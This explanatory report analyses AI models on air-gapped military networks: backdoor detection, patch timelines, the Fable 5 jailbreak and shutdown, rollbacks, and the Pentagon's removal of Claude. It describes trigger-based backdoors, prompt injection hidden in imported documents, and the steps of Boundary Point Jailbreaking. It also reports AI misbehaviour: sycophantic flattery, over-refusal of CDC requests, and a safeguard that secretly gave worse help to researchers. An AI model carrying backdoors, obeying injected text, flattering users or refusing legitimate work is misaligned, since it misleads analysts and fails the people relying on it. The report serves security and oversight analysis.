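A test of 3,000 prompts has a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects one prompt in a thousand, and a 99.7% chance of missing one that affects one in a million. On a network whose users send a million prompts a day, the rarer fault would still occur about once a day.

These figures depend on testers recognizing bad answers and on the fault appearing at random. Someone planting a backdoor would avoid that randomness, for example by making the model answer normally until a prompt contained a certain date or unusual phrase. Testers who never used that date or phrase would see nothing wrong. Testing with realistic tasks, as the Pentagon does, helps only if the trigger is likely to come up in those tasks.

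In auditing studies in 2025 and 2026, researchers planted behaviours in models and had other people look for them. The auditors found some and missed others, and no method worked reliably in every case.

The district court did not settle this technical question. Anthropic won the point because the government failed to rebut its evidence that the Pentagon's tests would be enough to find vulnerabilities the company had introduced. But the court also accepted that many military software suppliers could try to add unwanted functions without detection. The government relied on Ramasamy's description of the tests in its own arguments and offered no evidence that Pentagon engineers knew of a way past them.

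At the May hearing in the D.C. Circuit, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Their concern is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of sabotage, because a model can fail in ways nobody intended. A replacement from another company can too.

An air gap makes some kinds of sabotage less useful. A backdoored model can't send secrets to its developer over the internet, and a developer that can't see the prompts doesn't know when an operation is under way. The developer would have to choose a trigger in advance and hope it reached the model at the right moment. But agencies regularly import news articles and other outside documents into classified networks. If the trigger were a phrase in a public article, an analyst could set it off by asking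 the model for a summary.

An outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service, could also sabotage a model by bribing one of the developer's employees or tampering with the training data, and the developer could deliver the model without knowing. This risk has little to do with whether the Pentagon trusts Anthropic's leaders, and it applies equally to the suppliers that replaced Anthropic.

The Pentagon can reduce the damage from a backdoor that its tests miss. It can run the old and new versions on the same prompts for a while and have people examine any answers that differ. It can also require a person to check any answer that could lead to an attack. Neither measure requires knowing the trigger in advance, but the comparison works only if the trigger comes up while both versions are running and the old version doesn't have the same backdoor.

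## Patches and safety fixes without a live connection

An agency can decline a new version it distrusts, but it still has to address a serious flaw in the version it already runs. Behind an air gap, the repair time depends on which part of the system has to change and how many people have to handle the change before it takes effect.

### Four kinds of fix

The times in this table are rough estimates.

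| Fix | What crosses the air gap | Time to reach a public service once someone starts work | What must happen on the high side |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | A page of text, or nothing if cleared staff write it there | Minutes to hours | A trial on real tasks, then a settings change |
| Patch to serving software | The corrected program and every component it needs | Hours to days | Scanning, testing and a restart |
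| Retrained safeguard classifier | A small set of weights | Days to weeks | A test on the network's own kind of traffic |
| New model weights | The full weights or an adapter | Weeks to months | A full evaluation, approval and new links to applications |

The developer can suggest a new system prompt by phone, and a cleared administrator can type it in. But the prompt is only more text in the model's input, so a jailbreak, a request worded to get around the model's safeguards, can often override it. A new prompt is therefore better at correcting clumsy behaviour than at stopping a deliberate attack.

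Maintainers can patch serving software like any other program. The operator of a classified region still has to rerun some of the model's tests, because a new version of the software may do the arithmetic in a different order and slightly change the answers.

These patches matter because widely used serving software has had serious flaws. In August 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed several in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server that an attacker could combine to take over the server without logging in. That November the firm Oligo showed that several programs, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, unpacked data from the network with Python's pickle module, which could let an attacker run commands. Developers had copied the unsafe code from one project to another. In early 2026 vLLM's maintainers fixed a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a server by getting it to open a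 malicious video.

An attacker who takes over a server could read other users' prompts or copy the weights. The classified regions' choice of serving software isn't public, so they may have had none of these flaws. An air gap would limit who could reach a flaw but wouldn't fix the flaw.

To retrain a classifier, the developer collects examples of the attack and of harmless requests that resemble it, then measures how many of each the new version blocks. New weights are the slowest fix because the developer and the agency must each repeat their tests on the whole model.

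A developer with a live connection can also limit the damage while it works on a repair. OpenAI said in its survey response in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that it can restrict a model's functions, such as tool use. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recounts that users objected to a policy under which Anthropic's Fable 5 model gave less effective help with some requests about building frontier models and did not tell the user. Anthropic announced a change to the model's safeguards two days after release. On an isolated network, a hidden safeguard like that would have stayed in force until someone there changed it.

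### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy also spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that day, 11 June. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the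 models, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, three days after their release.

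The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but if its comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

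Anthropic made the repair by training a new classifier, without changing the main model's weights. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic gave no date for customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, promising only to restore their access "as quickly as possible". So even with a live connection, a cloud provider can add a step between the developer and the customer.

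### The same flaw in an isolated copy

There is no public evidence that anyone installed Fable 5 on a classified network, so the steps below are inferences about what would probably have happened if an agency had a copy there with the same classifiers.

1. Amazon's jailbreak would work on the copy, because the weights and classifiers are the same.
2. Anthropic's shutdown wouldn't affect the copy. It would keep answering until the cloud operator or the agency turned it off.
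3. The directive might not require them to. It barred foreign nationals, and most users of US classified networks are US citizens. The agency would have to make its own judgment of the risk.
4. Anthropic could describe the technique to the agency, but cleared staff would have to search the network's logs for signs of it. On the public service, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly so that it can study jailbreaks.
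5. Anthropic would train the new classifier on the low side, as it did in June. The ban on foreign employees could slow this work.
6. The classifier would cross the air gap quickly, but the agency would have to test it for false alarms. A team that writes military software might find that it blocks too much of its work.
7. The agency would also need Opus 4.8 on the network. Without it, blocked requests would simply fail.

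A government variant might not need a fix. Claude Gov had no blocking classifier, and its usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations, so some of its users could legitimately want the help that Amazon's researchers got only by using a jailbreak.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from someone finding a flaw to a fix working on the network:

exposure window = time to disclose + repair + transfer + test + install

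Disclosure ends when both the developer and the network's operator know about the flaw. Transfer includes packaging, scanning and waiting for a slot on the one-way link. Here is an illustrative calculation for the four kinds of fix, in days:

| Fix | Disclose | Repair | Transfer | Test | Install | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Patch to serving software | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 18 |
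| Retrained classifier | 2 | 18 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 38 |
| New model weights | 2 | 60 | 5 | 30 | 7 | 104 |

The 18-day figure for repairing a classifier is the time between the Fable 5 directive and the lifting of the controls. It probably overstates the engineering time, because Anthropic and the government were also negotiating during that period. The other numbers are assumptions.

For the classifier, repair and testing take 32 of the 38 days, so a faster transfer would hardly help. The installation schedule could matter more. If the network accepts changes only once a month, a finished fix waits an average of 15 days, which extends the window to 53 days.

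The sum is too high if the agency can overlap some steps, for example by preparing its tests while the developer is still working on the repair. It is too low if an attacker found the flaw before the researchers did.

Turning the model off ends the exposure before a fix is ready. The public could use Amazon's jailbreak on Fable 5 for three days at most, although the fix took weeks. An agency that learned of the flaw in two days and took one more to decide could also limit its exposure to three days, but it would then be without the model for the other 35 days until the fix was in place. That might be acceptable for a tool that summarizes news, but a commander using the model in an operation might reasonably prefer to keep it running despite the flaw.

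### Deadlines for software but not for behaviour

The day after Fable 5's release, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian agencies' networks, issued new patching rules. CISA (2026) told agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly but allowed them to delay fixing lower-risk ones. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies have 180 days to start meeting the timelines, which makes the deadline 7 December 2026.

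The directive's shortest deadline is three days, for a flaw that meets all four of its risk factors, which include giving an attacker total control and affecting a publicly exposed device. The agency must also check for signs that someone has already broken in. A CISA official said in Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies could meet that deadline. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day category and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop.

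CISA's directives don't cover national security systems, which include classified networks. The Pentagon sends its own units vulnerability notices with compliance dates, and a 2022 presidential memorandum let the director of the National Security Agency issue binding directives for national security systems. Even if CISA's rules applied, an air-gapped server's flaws wouldn't meet the test for the three-day deadline, because the server isn't publicly exposed.

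Deadlines don't guarantee quick patches. In 2025, organizations of many kinds fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, according to figures from Verizon's annual data breach report quoted by CyberScoop. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. Most of these organizations presumably had internet connections, so air gaps are far from the only cause of slow patching. The Pentagon has had trouble with patching too. *Lessons Learned from DoW OIG Reports on Cyber Vulnerability and Patch Management* (2026), published in June by the Department of War Office of Inspector General, summarizes lessons from past audits to help prevent "repeated deficiencies".

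Networks that are slow to install patches also have less time to do so before flaws become public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window for software flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest. In the example above, a finished patch needs 11 days to cross the air gap, pass its tests and go into service. If the details of a flaw come out 30 days after Anthropic reports it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers would have 19 days to write a patch in time to protect the classified network before publication, compared with 79 under the old policy. If the network installs patches once a month, the 19 days shrink to an average of four.

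Delaying publication of a flaw's details doesn't fully protect networks still waiting for the patch, because attackers can sometimes work out the flaw from the patch itself, as Anthropic notes in its description of Fable 5's safeguards. A public patch can therefore put a classified network at greater risk until the network receives it.

There appears to be no comparable public deadline for correcting a fault in a model's behaviour. The General Services Administration's new contract clause requires a supplier to report some harmful changes within seven days but sets no deadline for repairs. CISA's list covers flaws in software and hardware products, so a jailbreak normally wouldn't appear on it, and an ordinary vulnerability scanner wouldn't check for one.

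Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic has opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and promises to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately against the most severe ones, such as a jailbreak attackers are using to cripple a power grid. This promise is voluntary, and Anthropic can't keep it on a network it can't access.

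The industry has made more progress on measuring severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a five-level scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. The scale allows a higher rating when no fix is possible in the near term. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar system in November, modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. CNAS wants the government to set up a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak, rates it, and matches the response to the risk, from a patch to cutting off public access.

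A three-day deadline for repairing model behaviour would often be impossible to meet. Every model has some jailbreaks, and retraining even a small classifier can take weeks. The CISA directive doesn't address software flaws that have no patch either, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, from the law firm Wiley. A more practical rule for classified networks would give an official three days after learning about a serious fault to turn the model off, restrict it, or accept the risk in writing.

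### Does isolation make fixes less urgent?

An air gap makes some unpatched flaws less dangerous. Outsiders can't type prompts into a classified network, and its users have clearances and accounts in their own names. Many safeguards on public models exist to keep strangers from getting help with cyberattacks or weapons. If an agency's staff do such work lawfully, a jailbreak that gives them the same help does little harm.

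Clearances don't stop every insider, though. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a top secret clearance, posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord. A language model could help someone like him find and summarize secrets much faster.

How much extra material a jailbreak could expose depends on which part of the system checks permissions. If the document library withholds from the model every file the user isn't cleared to read, no prompt can get those files out of the model. If the model can open every file and is only instructed not to share restricted ones, a jailbreak could expose them all. An agency with the second design should change it, because someone will eventually find another jailbreak.

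Hostile text is a more serious problem, because adversaries write some of the intercepted messages, captured files and news articles that agencies import. A foreign intelligence service could hide an instruction in such a document, for example telling the model to leave a certain company out of every summary. This attack, called prompt injection, could mislead analysts even though the attacker wouldn't see the summaries.

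The attacker can also practise on the public version of the same model. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026 that needs only the model's replies. It adds random distortions to a set of harmful prompts so that some get through, and counts how many. It then adjusts the attack text to raise that count while gradually removing the distortions, until the undistorted prompts get through too. In April, after six hours of testing, the institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request. An attacker could probably refine instructions hidden in a document by similar trial and error.

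An attack that works on the public version should work on an isolated copy with the same weights and safeguards, and it will keep working there after the developer has fixed the public service. Attackers may learn what to try from the announcement of the fix. A government variant is harder to practise on if its weights aren't public and differ from the commercial model's, but attacks often carry over between related models.

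As a rough illustration, suppose people use a jailbreak 100 times a day on a public service that blocks it after three days, for 300 uses in all. On an isolated network, an insider or a hostile document uses it once every ten days during the 38-day window, or about four times. The isolated copy is the bigger danger only if each use there does roughly 80 times as much damage. That is unlikely for a jailbreak that helps with routine hacking, but one that produces a false intelligence summary could well do that much damage if the summary leads to an attack on the wrong building.

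### Fixing excessive refusals

Some fixes have to loosen a safeguard. The commercial version of Claude needed such a fix after it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California doesn't reproduce the prompts, but a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and a commercial model could mistake such questions for weapons research.

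Anthropic described the problem as "almost resolved" in its correspondence with the Pentagon, which began on 4 December 2025. The order doesn't give the date of the first refusal or the change that fixed the problem, so it's unclear how long the repair took. The government's lawyers repeatedly brought up the incident, but the court found nothing in the record suggesting that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently.

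*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives more detail about a similar repair to Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology questions blocked. The company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, asking experts for comments, preparing new training data and retraining the classifier. Staff then checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. After the update of 7 August, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a less capable model in Anthropic's tests. It still passes virology and toxicology questions to that model, so professional researchers in those fields gained much less than ordinary users.

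Suppose a biodefence team had been using Fable 5 with the original classifier on a classified network. If transfer, testing and installation took 18 days, as in the earlier example, the improved classifier would have reached the team on 25 August. Until then, the agency could have made the old classifier less strict, if its contract allowed that.

This wouldn't help with Claude Gov, because its refusals come from the weights. If a new system prompt didn't help either, the team would have to use another company's model or wait for new weights, which took 104 days in the example.

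Users usually notice an unwanted refusal right away, but a security flaw can go unseen for months. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. For example, Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. An agency should therefore test any stricter safeguard on a sample of its own legitimate requests before installing it. On a classified network, only the agency can assemble that sample.

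## Retirement, rollback and forced removal

When no patch can fix a model, an agency can go back to an earlier version or take the model out of service. The agency may also have to give up a version that works well if the supplier retires it or the government bans it, as happened to Claude in 2026.

### How public services retire models

Developers retire old versions mainly because each one ties up processors that could serve a newer model. They normally tell customers the shutdown date in advance. The old version works until that date, and requests to it fail afterwards.

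The table gives the terms in late 2025 and early 2026 for customers who build a model into their own software. Amazon Bedrock is a service for renting models from several developers.

| Service | How long a version stays available | Notice before shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usually at least a year, by the dates it publishes | At least 60 days |
| OpenAI | Varies by model | Varies; three months for the GPT-4.5 preview in 2025 |
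| Microsoft Azure | At least 12 months | At least 60 days |
| Amazon Bedrock | At least 12 months | At least six months |

People who use a chatbot directly can get much less warning. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying customers within days because so many users complained. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

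Even 60 days' notice can be too short for a classified network. If an agency needs 65 days to prepare, transfer, test and approve a new version, as in an earlier example, and starts on the day of the notice, it loses the old version five days before the new one is ready.

Slow delivery also shortens a version's supported life. If a classified region retired each version a year after its public release, GPT-5.2 would have had 330 days left when it reached Microsoft's classified clouds, but GPT-4o would have had only 117 days left when Microsoft announced the top secret authorization.

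According to Microsoft's documentation, some models retire later in Azure Government, the company's unclassified government cloud, than in its commercial cloud. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have a public retirement schedule for its secret and top secret regions.

### When the developer can't switch a model off

On a classified network, a developer's retirement notice doesn't stop anything. The old version keeps answering until someone there turns it off.

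An agency that runs its own installation decides when to remove an old model version. In a shared cloud region, the operator may decide, and an operator short of processors has good reason to remove an old version to make room for a new one. An agency that needs the old version longer should have its contract require the operator to keep it available.

An agency that keeps running a retired model loses support for it. The developer stops retraining safeguard classifiers for that version, and its engineers gradually forget how the version behaves. The maintainers of the serving software may also drop support for the model's architecture. If a later release of that software fixes a serious security flaw but can't load the old weights, the agency has to either go without the fix or stop using the model.

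A supplier could build a shutdown date into a model before delivery, for example by encrypting the weights so that they load only with a key that expires. There is no public evidence of such a key on US classified networks, but an agency should ask the supplier about one before accepting a model. The procurement law that the D.C. Circuit applied to Anthropic covers manipulation of a product's "disposition, or retirement", so a hidden expiry date meant to disrupt military work could count as a supply chain risk.

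Without a shutdown date, an old version can stay in use because nobody is responsible for removing it. The agency can prevent this by setting its own retirement date on the day it installs a version and extending the date only if someone can explain why the version is still needed.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

A rollback puts an earlier version back into service after a newer one fails. The best-known example is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. By OpenAI's own account, the company went through these steps:

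1. It tested the update before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.
2. It finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later, complaints had made the problem obvious.
3. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery while engineers prepared a full rollback.
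4. On 28 April it began moving users back to the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.
5. It investigated the cause and announced that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches.

OpenAI needed about four days in all, and had most of the harm under control after two. It could act so quickly because it still had the old version, controlled the processors and the chatbot, and didn't need anyone else's approval. A classified network can match this only if it has four things ready:

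- The earlier version has to be on site. Storing a terabyte of weights costs very little, so there is rarely a good reason to delete the last version straight away. If the operator has deleted it, the developer has to send it again. With the five days for transfer and seven for installation assumed earlier for new weights, that takes 12 days even without new tests.
- The network needs enough processors. If both versions run all the time, the switch takes seconds but needs about twice the capacity. If the old version waits on disk, reading a terabyte at 5 gigabytes per second takes a little over three minutes, but the operator has to stop the new version first, which interrupts everyone's work.
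- The earlier version needs a valid authorization. If the authorizing official withdrew approval when the new version arrived, the agency has to ask for it again in the middle of a crisis. The official can avoid this by approving the old version as a fallback for a fixed period. But if the agency replaced it because of a security flaw, a rollback brings the flaw back.
- The applications must still work with it. An integrator may have rewritten prompts for the new version, trained an adapter for it, or started sending it documents too long for the old one to read. The integrator should keep the old prompts and settings alongside the old weights and restore them together.

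Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't correct work that the faulty version has already done. If 2,000 analysts each filed three summaries a day with the faulty version for ten days, the agency has 60,000 documents to consider. It can find them quickly if the software labelled each one with the version that produced it. Otherwise, it has to infer the version from each document's date, which is unreliable if the agency switched users over in stages.

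### The order to remove Claude

Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems was much harder than a rollback because the department had no other model on its classified networks to return to. Emil Michael told Fortune (2026) that leaders were alarmed to find the Pentagon "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks "as soon as practical", and within 180 days. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dates the order 5 March, while Bot Mutiny, summarizing the D.C. Circuit's opinion, gives 6 March, so the deadline was 1 or 2 September. The order also covered defence contractors, and officials were to write the ban into current and future contracts. According to press reports in March, the order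 allowed exemptions for critical missions with no workable alternative.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Treasury had removed all Anthropic models from its systems by the end of the first week of March, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, but on 2 March it was still telling employees to find out what depended on the model and look for alternatives.

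The Pentagon didn't have a full picture of its own use of Anthropic's tools. Defense One (2026) reported in February that the department was asking its commands how much they used them. Anthropic could have helped with some of this, and Dario Amodei had repeatedly offered to assist if the department chose another supplier.

### Estimates from minutes to 18 months

Before the order, a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Estimates of how long it would take varied widely. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the swap itself at minutes, and a source close to Palantir called it "simple". Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* put the removal at three months or more.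 Users in the department told Capacity (2026) that replacing Claude across their existing work could take up to 18 months.

These estimates are compatible because they describe different jobs:

| Job | Estimate or result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Install a different model | Minutes | Scientific American |
| Start the transition in operations | More than a month from mid-March | Bloomberg Government |
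| Remove Claude from Pentagon systems | At least three months | Security Management |
| Replace Claude in all existing workflows | Up to 18 months | Capacity |
| Move about 90% of classified work | Done by 10 September, 189 days after 5 March | Vincent |

Most of the work was in the software around the model. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Code written with that tool can run without Claude, but prompts tuned to Claude may work badly with another model. A source told Air Force Times (2026) that Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software.

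The district court noted that contractors also supply products they created with Anthropic's technology but that may not contain Claude. Its summary of the removal order leaves unclear whether those products had to be removed too. If so, contractors would have had to trace which code they had written with Claude's help, and few companies keep adequate records for that.

A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work. Developers were frustrated at losing agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Their reluctance is understandable, since someone who had spent months building an agent had to rebuild it with no guarantee that the new one would be as good.

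### Testing the replacements

The Pentagon began testing rival models in early March, within days of the decision to drop Anthropic. According to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, 25 of the department's "power users" tried models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to see which they preferred. The tests continued through the spring.

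Heavy users are good judges of whether a model suits their work, but 25 is a small sample for choosing between models of similar quality. If two models were equally good and each user picked one at random, one of them would get at least 17 of the 25 votes about 11% of the time. People also tend to prefer answers that are fast and well written, and can miss factual errors in them. The test could show which model people were willing to use, but the department still needed to measure how often each one was wrong.

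Operators replacing Claude had to reconfigure the data they fed to the models and re-examine how they shared data in real time with intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. They then had to revalidate, checking that each replacement worked as the military expected, according to Defense One. An agency with a good set of test questions and known answers can run them on a new model in an afternoon, but one that has relied on users' experience has to write the questions first.

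Users also have to learn the new model's faults. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. She told Scientific American that the risk could rise slightly at first, because people would check for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

### What had gone by the end of 2026

Michael gave his 90% figure on 10 September, more than a week after the 180-day deadline. Vincent reported that Michael expected the work still on Claude to move by the end of the month. Exemptions may have covered that work.

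The BBC's report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude came 214 days after the date the district court gave for the order. That is more than twice the three-month minimum, so the short estimate was too optimistic. It is also well under 18 months, but that estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, because the department could finish removing Claude by abandoning some workflows instead of rebuilding them all.

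Michael also didn't explain what the 90% measured, which could be a share of systems, users or requests. For example, if nine small tools had moved and one large one hadn't, 90% of the systems would have moved but perhaps only half of the requests. There is no public count for contractors, who also had to remove Claude from their defence work.

### What changing models costs

The Pentagon hasn't published what the removal cost, but adapting workflows to a new model can take months even if the swap itself takes minutes. Suppose a command has 200 workflows built on one model, and adapting and testing each takes one person five days. That is 1,000 days of work, so a team of ten needs 100 working days, or 20 weeks.

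The next change should take less work. If the team keeps its test questions and separates its prompts from the rest of the software, each workflow might take two days instead of five, and the whole job eight weeks. Switching to a new version from the same developer should be easier still, because it usually has more in common with the old one than a rival's model does.

Michael, who wants the Pentagon to have several suppliers, said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a success. A second supplier protects the department only if its model is already authorized and connected to the software people use. A contract with a company whose model wasn't yet on the network would have saved little time in March.

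Keeping a second model ready requires more testing. If each supplier updates its model twice a year and each workflow takes two days to retest, 200 workflows need 800 days of work a year with one supplier and 1,600 with two, a difference of roughly four full-time staff. The command could instead keep only its 20 most important workflows ready on the second model, which would add 80 days of work a year. This seems the better choice for most agencies, since a delay of some months in a tool that formats reports does little harm.

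### What happens to the weights

The public record doesn't show what happened to the copies of Claude Gov. According to the district court's summary, the order requires the department to remove Anthropic's products, but the summary doesn't mention whether anyone had to delete the weights, return them or store them offline.

Returning the model weights to Anthropic makes little sense, because Anthropic has its own copy and the drives normally have to stay in the classified environment. Deleting a file normally removes only the computer's record of where the file is, so to erase the weights the operator can overwrite the data or, if the drive is encrypted, destroy the key. When a classified drive leaves service, the National Security Agency's rules can require physical destruction, which for solid-state drives means grinding them into particles about 2 millimetres across.

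Proving that no copy of a model's weights remains is harder than deleting them from the servers that run it. Copies may also be in backups, on the drive used to bring the weights in, or on a contractor's test machine. The agency can check the places it knows about and sign a certificate of deletion, but the developer can't inspect a classified network to confirm that the weights are gone. A forgotten copy is a real risk for a developer whose models are worth billions of dollars, although a thief would still have to get it off the network.

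An agency may want to keep an offline copy of the model for later investigations. The contract should specify how long the agency may keep it and for what purpose.

In November 2025, Anthropic publicly committed to preserve its own copies of the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models to users and researchers, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. Anthropic doesn't have to keep offering a model it preserves, but it could bring the model back later.

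The commitment doesn't clearly cover Claude Gov, which Anthropic never released to the public. It also doesn't stop the Pentagon from deleting its copies. Deleting an unmodified copy matters little as long as Anthropic keeps the original. But if an agency has fine-tuned a model on classified documents, the fine-tuned version may exist only on the classified network, so the developer couldn't restore it if the agency deleted it.

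## What developers can no longer see

A developer can't see how people use its model on a classified network, just as it can't confirm that the weights have been removed from one. On its public service, the developer learns something from almost every request. In an air-gapped deployment, that information stays with the agency and the cloud operator, so the developer learns of a fault or misuse only if someone with access reports it.

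### What survives the air gap

The last column of this table follows the court record on Claude where it covers the point, and otherwise gives the likeliest arrangement.

| Source of information | On the developer's public service | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The developer can store and study them, within its contracts and privacy terms | The developer can't see them; the agency may keep logs |
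| Refusals | The developer can count them by topic and version | The developer knows only of those that users report |
| Error rates and speed | The developer measures them continuously | The cloud operator measures them and may pass on a summary |
| Patterns of misuse | The developer can compare thousands of accounts | Any alerts stay on the network |
| Complaints | Users often attach the conversation, or complain in public | They come through the agency or integrator, often without the prompt |

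On a developer's public services, privacy rules limit which conversations its engineers may read, and some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer stores nothing. But the developer still runs the servers, so it can tell when answers slow down or requests start to fail.

### What the court found about Claude Gov

The best evidence about a real classified deployment is an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov's monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the monitor's risk scores or the prompts.

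The order doesn't specify who reads the scores, or whether anyone does. If nobody reads them, they can't stop misuse as it happens, though they could help an investigator later.

Anthropic testified that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. That feedback may well reflect good performance, but a company that can't see prompts or errors would get the same feedback if users had problems and didn't report them. Anthropic learned of the commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because someone told the company about them.

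A developer can also ask how its model is being used, but this proved risky for Anthropic. After one of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, Emil Michael cited the question in his memorandum as part of the company's "hostile posture". The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the operation's legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Other developers now have a reason not to ask, even when they only want to know whether the model worked.

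### Three bugs that users noticed first

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse on Anthropic's public service without changing the model's weights. The company blamed "infrastructure bugs alone" in a postmortem quoted by Willison (2025).

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, a set of notes by snowan, reports that Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of processor, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and that each needed its own adjustments. The first of three bugs sent some ordinary requests to servers meant for very long documents. The second was a faulty setting that could put Thai or Chinese characters into an answer to an English question. The third, in a compiler (the program that translates code for a particular processor), sometimes made the model overlook the most likely next word.

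The repair dates in this table come from FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* (2025).

| Bug | Introduced | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September; 18 September on Amazon's service | 30; 44 |
| Faulty setting that corrupted answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault | 25 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | 10; 18 |

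Users noticed the problem before Anthropic understood it. At first the routing bug affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it worse, and complaints jumped. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic didn't immediately connect the complaints with the change. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared and 14 days after complaints jumped, it announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

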